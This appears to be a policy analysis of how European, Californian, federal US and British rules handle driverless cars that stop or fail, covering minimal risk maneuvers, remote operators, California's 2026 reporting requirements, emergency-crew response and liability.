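European authorities approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it, while the US government relies largely on manufacturers' own assessments. According to Kröger and Brettin's summary of the European rules, a driverless car must begin a minimal risk maneuver if it can't perform the driving task, reaches the limits of its operational design domain or gets "stuck". The last trigger, which is not in SAE International's definition of fallback, would apply to a car that hesitates at a dark traffic light.

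Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving also requires the car to stop in the safest place possible and switch on its hazard lights, to protect its occupants and everyone else. This is stricter than a definition that accepts any stable stop, but it doesn't settle Bryant Walker Smith's case of a car that hits a deer and can no longer find the shoulder.

The German law also requires a human "technical supervisor" who can remotely switch off the automated system and approve maneuvers. According to Kröger and Brettin, after a stop the supervisor checks the maneuver the car proposes and accepts it, or picks one of several. If the car asks for an alternative, the supervisor must suggest one.

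In Switzerland, if the automated system can't leave a minimal risk condition on its own, only a driver at the scene may move the car. This rule prevents a bad remote restart but makes the wait longer.

If a manufacturer's safety concept relies on a remote operator, EU rules require cameras that show the operator the cabin and the vehicle's surroundings. But the rules leave the operating procedure to the manufacturer's manual. Kröger and Brettin found no instructions for what to do when a fault persists and somebody has to remove the car from the road.

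### When California lets the safety driver leave

Under rules California adopted on April 28, 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial driverless service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the distance for each test phase as 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000.

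*California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, reports that no other state sets a number of test miles. It also notes research suggesting that proof of safety would take hundreds of millions of miles. A fleet that drives 50,000 miles without an injury crash could still have a true rate of 60 injury crashes per million miles, about 16 times the rate Waymo uses for human drivers. If safety drivers prevented contacts as rarely as Waymo's did in 2019, four out of five test phases of that length would include no prevented contacts. The requirement can therefore expose a very bad system but can't show that a good one no longer needs its safety driver.

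Companies must fill that gap with a safety case. They must describe the evidence behind it, and the DMV may bring in outside experts to review it. A company that wants to extend driverless testing to a new operational design domain must first test there with a safety driver. This rule is sensible because a system trained on city streets may be poorly prepared for freeway roadworks.

Companies must also describe how the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition, and how it makes a controlled stop if a failure prevents that. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the rules, replaces the old definition of this condition, a "low-risk operating condition", with SAE International's, which doesn't imply that the stopped car is safe.

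California's DMV had also planned to ask how quickly a company would retrieve a stopped car, from where and with how many people. It dropped these questions because companies objected that the answers change with their operations, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the rules. Companies now have to describe only the roles of the staff involved, so the DMV can approve a fleet without knowing how long its stops are likely to last.

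If a driverless fleet performs badly, the DMV can now order a person back on board instead of suspending the company's permit. It can also limit a fleet's size, its hours, and the roads and weather it drives in. It used this power in November 2026 to bar Waymo from freeways.

According to the California State Assembly, the person on board may be a test driver or "support personnel". The difference matters if "support personnel" includes safety monitors without full controls, because they could stop a car in a closed lane but not drive it out.

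The rules for remote staff also depend on whether they drive. Remote drivers need a permit and a clean driving record, while remote assistants need only a valid license, which may be foreign. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for no more than 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but the Assembly found no such limit for remote drivers of other vehicles. Taxi drivers in California must take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving, so they have more protection against fatigue than remote robotaxi drivers, who steer over a delayed video link.

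### What replaced disengagement reports

California dropped its annual disengagement reports because the DMV thought they provided little information about safety. Companies had argued that test drivers often switch off the system for routine reasons or out of caution. Three kinds of report and monthly mileage figures replace the annual reports.

| Report | What triggers it | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
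| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Testing with a driver |
| Immobilization | A car stops in an active lane, cannot continue, and someone must retrieve or drive it | Driverless testing and commercial service |
| Hard braking | The car loses at least 3 m/s while braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Testing only |

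The rules gave companies 120 days to prepare, which puts the start in late August 2026 if the period began when the DMV adopted them.

The system-failure report may leave out the errors that safety drivers are most useful for catching. Suppose the software mispredicts a cyclist's path, every component works as designed, and the driver brakes in time. Under the old definition, this was a disengagement because safety required the driver to take over. Under the new one, the company has to report it only if the misprediction counts as a "malfunction". The definition includes "degraded" performance, so a strict regulator could count the misprediction, but a company could argue that the software was working normally and made a bad prediction.

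The DMV says the old reports covered any deactivation, even a precautionary one, although the definition the Assembly quoted was narrower. Limiting the category to malfunctions excludes some useful events along with the uninformative ones. The DMV could keep that limit and still capture the useful events by also asking for every takeover that a simulation shows prevented a collision.

Immobilization reports should be more informative. Companies must report where the car stopped, the speed limit there, how many minutes it stood and what they tried before a person moved it. They must also say whether it blocked emergency crews, stopped on rail tracks or was one of several cars stopped at once. Combined with the mileage reports, these details should show for the first time how long cars stand in fast and slow traffic per thousand miles. Under California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting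 Template* (2025), however, manufacturers of privately owned cars need not give the date and time, which would make it harder to spot many cars failing in the same storm.

The definition also excludes a car that blocks a lane for half an hour and then drives off after a remote assistant answers its question, which is a large omission. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the Assembly. Many of those stops presumably ended when a remote worker replied or the car found a gap, so they would not count as immobilizations. A queue of 300 cars waiting for answers, as in the earlier example, could be entirely missing from the new data.

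Companies also have some room to decide what they report. They must report a stop if a remote driver has to move the car out of its lane, but not if a remote assistant advises the car and it moves itself. Waymo's tool for prompting a car forward at 2 mph is close to the boundary between the two, so the DMV will have to decide how to classify it.

The braking reports will provide little information about passengers' comfort. A stop at the UN regulation's 4 m/s² falls below California's threshold, as does repeated braking at 3 m/s² when other cars cut in. The reports also exclude commercial trips and streets with speed limits below 35 mph, where much of a robotaxi's stop-and-go driving happens.

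The DMV set the threshold high so that the public would not mistake sensible braking for dangerous driving. That concern is fair, because a car should brake hard to avoid a child. The reports may still help explain rear-end crashes. They list the type of object that triggered the braking, its distance and the car's closing speed, so an analyst could identify cars that braked hard for an object that posed little danger.

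### Answering emergency crews

Since July 1, 2026, California has required companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds, on a dedicated telephone line and through a two-way link at the vehicle. The person who answers must know the car's situation. During the power cut, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes.

Even when a worker answers promptly, getting the car out of the way may take several minutes. The rule may also be hard to enforce. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, asked for monthly figures on how many calls companies answer within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes, and complained that the draft rules and the DMV's explanation did not mention the idea. Averages would hide the calls that matter most, because a company could answer quickly all year and then leave dispatchers waiting during the next blackout.

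Emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars electronically. The company then has two minutes to instruct its fleet to leave. The deadline applies only to that instruction, so a car stuck at a junction inside the area may still be there much later.

The federal government has so far relied on warnings and recalls. In a letter to developers dated July 8, 2026, NHTSA (2026) said it had documented several cases of driverless cars entering emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flares, smoke and cones. It rejected the idea that these were rare "edge cases" and called the problem a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system that performs inadequately even though nothing has broken. Under that definition, a developer can't defend blocking an ambulance by showing that every part worked as designed.

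NHTSA told the developers to focus on the problem and said it would schedule meetings by the end of the month. The letter set no performance standard and no deadline for a fix. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* says the agency has begun work on national competency standards and its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017. It was still preparing both that July. The agency's most concrete steps since then, including Waymo's November recalls and the new inquiry into school buses, have concerned particular failures.

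Federal law could also weaken California's rules. The SELF-DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would stop states from restricting automated driving systems whose manufacturers have developed a safety case, according to the law firm Sidley. Depending on how courts read the bill, California might lose its mileage requirement and perhaps its power to require a person on board again. Covington, another law firm, thinks existing federal authority may already override some of the state's equipment rules, such as the required light showing the automated system is on.

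### Who is liable when the fallback fails

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has the clearest rule on who is responsible after a takeover request. Its main provisions are not yet in force, and the government has aimed to bring them in during the second half of 2027. While an approved system is driving, the person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives. This protection continues after a takeover request until the time allowed for the handover runs out. From then on the person is responsible as a driver, even if they have not taken control.

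The Act also requires an approved car to be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. The law therefore treats the person as the driver while requiring the car to keep control. If such a car stops in its lane and another vehicle hits it, prosecutors could investigate the person who ignored the alert, and regulators could investigate why the car stopped there. Victims don't have to wait for the outcome to be compensated, because under a 2018 law the insurer pays for damage an automated vehicle causes while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

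In Germany, a Level 3 driver may look away from the road but must take over without delay when the car signals them to, or when it is obvious that they should. If the car injures somebody, its registered keeper is liable up to a limit, regardless of fault. The driver is also liable unless they can show that they were not at fault, which would be very hard for a driver who slept through an alert. Whether the person or the software failed makes little difference to the victim, but it matters more to the keeper's insurer, which may try to recover its costs from the manufacturer.

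American juries can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault for a fatal 2019 crash to a Tesla driver and 33% to Tesla. The driver had been using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, and was reaching for his dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. By contrast, prosecutors charged only the safety driver after the Uber crash in Tempe.

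When a driverless car stops badly, no driver shares the blame, so responsibility falls more clearly on the company. California requires manufacturers to prove they can pay $5 million in damages. But a victim still has to show that the stop caused the harm, which is much harder when the car delayed an ambulance than when someone collided with it.

Crash victims may also have little evidence. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a draft of the rules for commercial service, requires a recorder that covers the 30 seconds before a collision. This is long enough to capture a 10-second takeover request and the driver's failure to respond. But if a car has stood in a lane for 20 minutes before someone hits it, the required recording shows only a stationary car. The victim would need the company's own logs to learn why the car stopped and whether anyone answered its request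 for help.

Penalties for bad stops are weaker still. NHTSA notes in its letter that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews can be fined or even jailed. In California, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. The manufacturer must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it urgent. The Assembly found no set penalty for receiving a notice and no clear way for police to check that the DMV got it.

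A company therefore pays little for a stop that blocks a street but injures nobody, unless the DMV restricts its permit. California could change that by charging for each minute a car stands in an active lane, and much more per minute when the car blocks an emergency crew. The immobilization reports will already include how long each car was stopped, but the charge would also have to cover cars that eventually drive away. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to leave a car waiting for remote advice instead of sending someone to move it.
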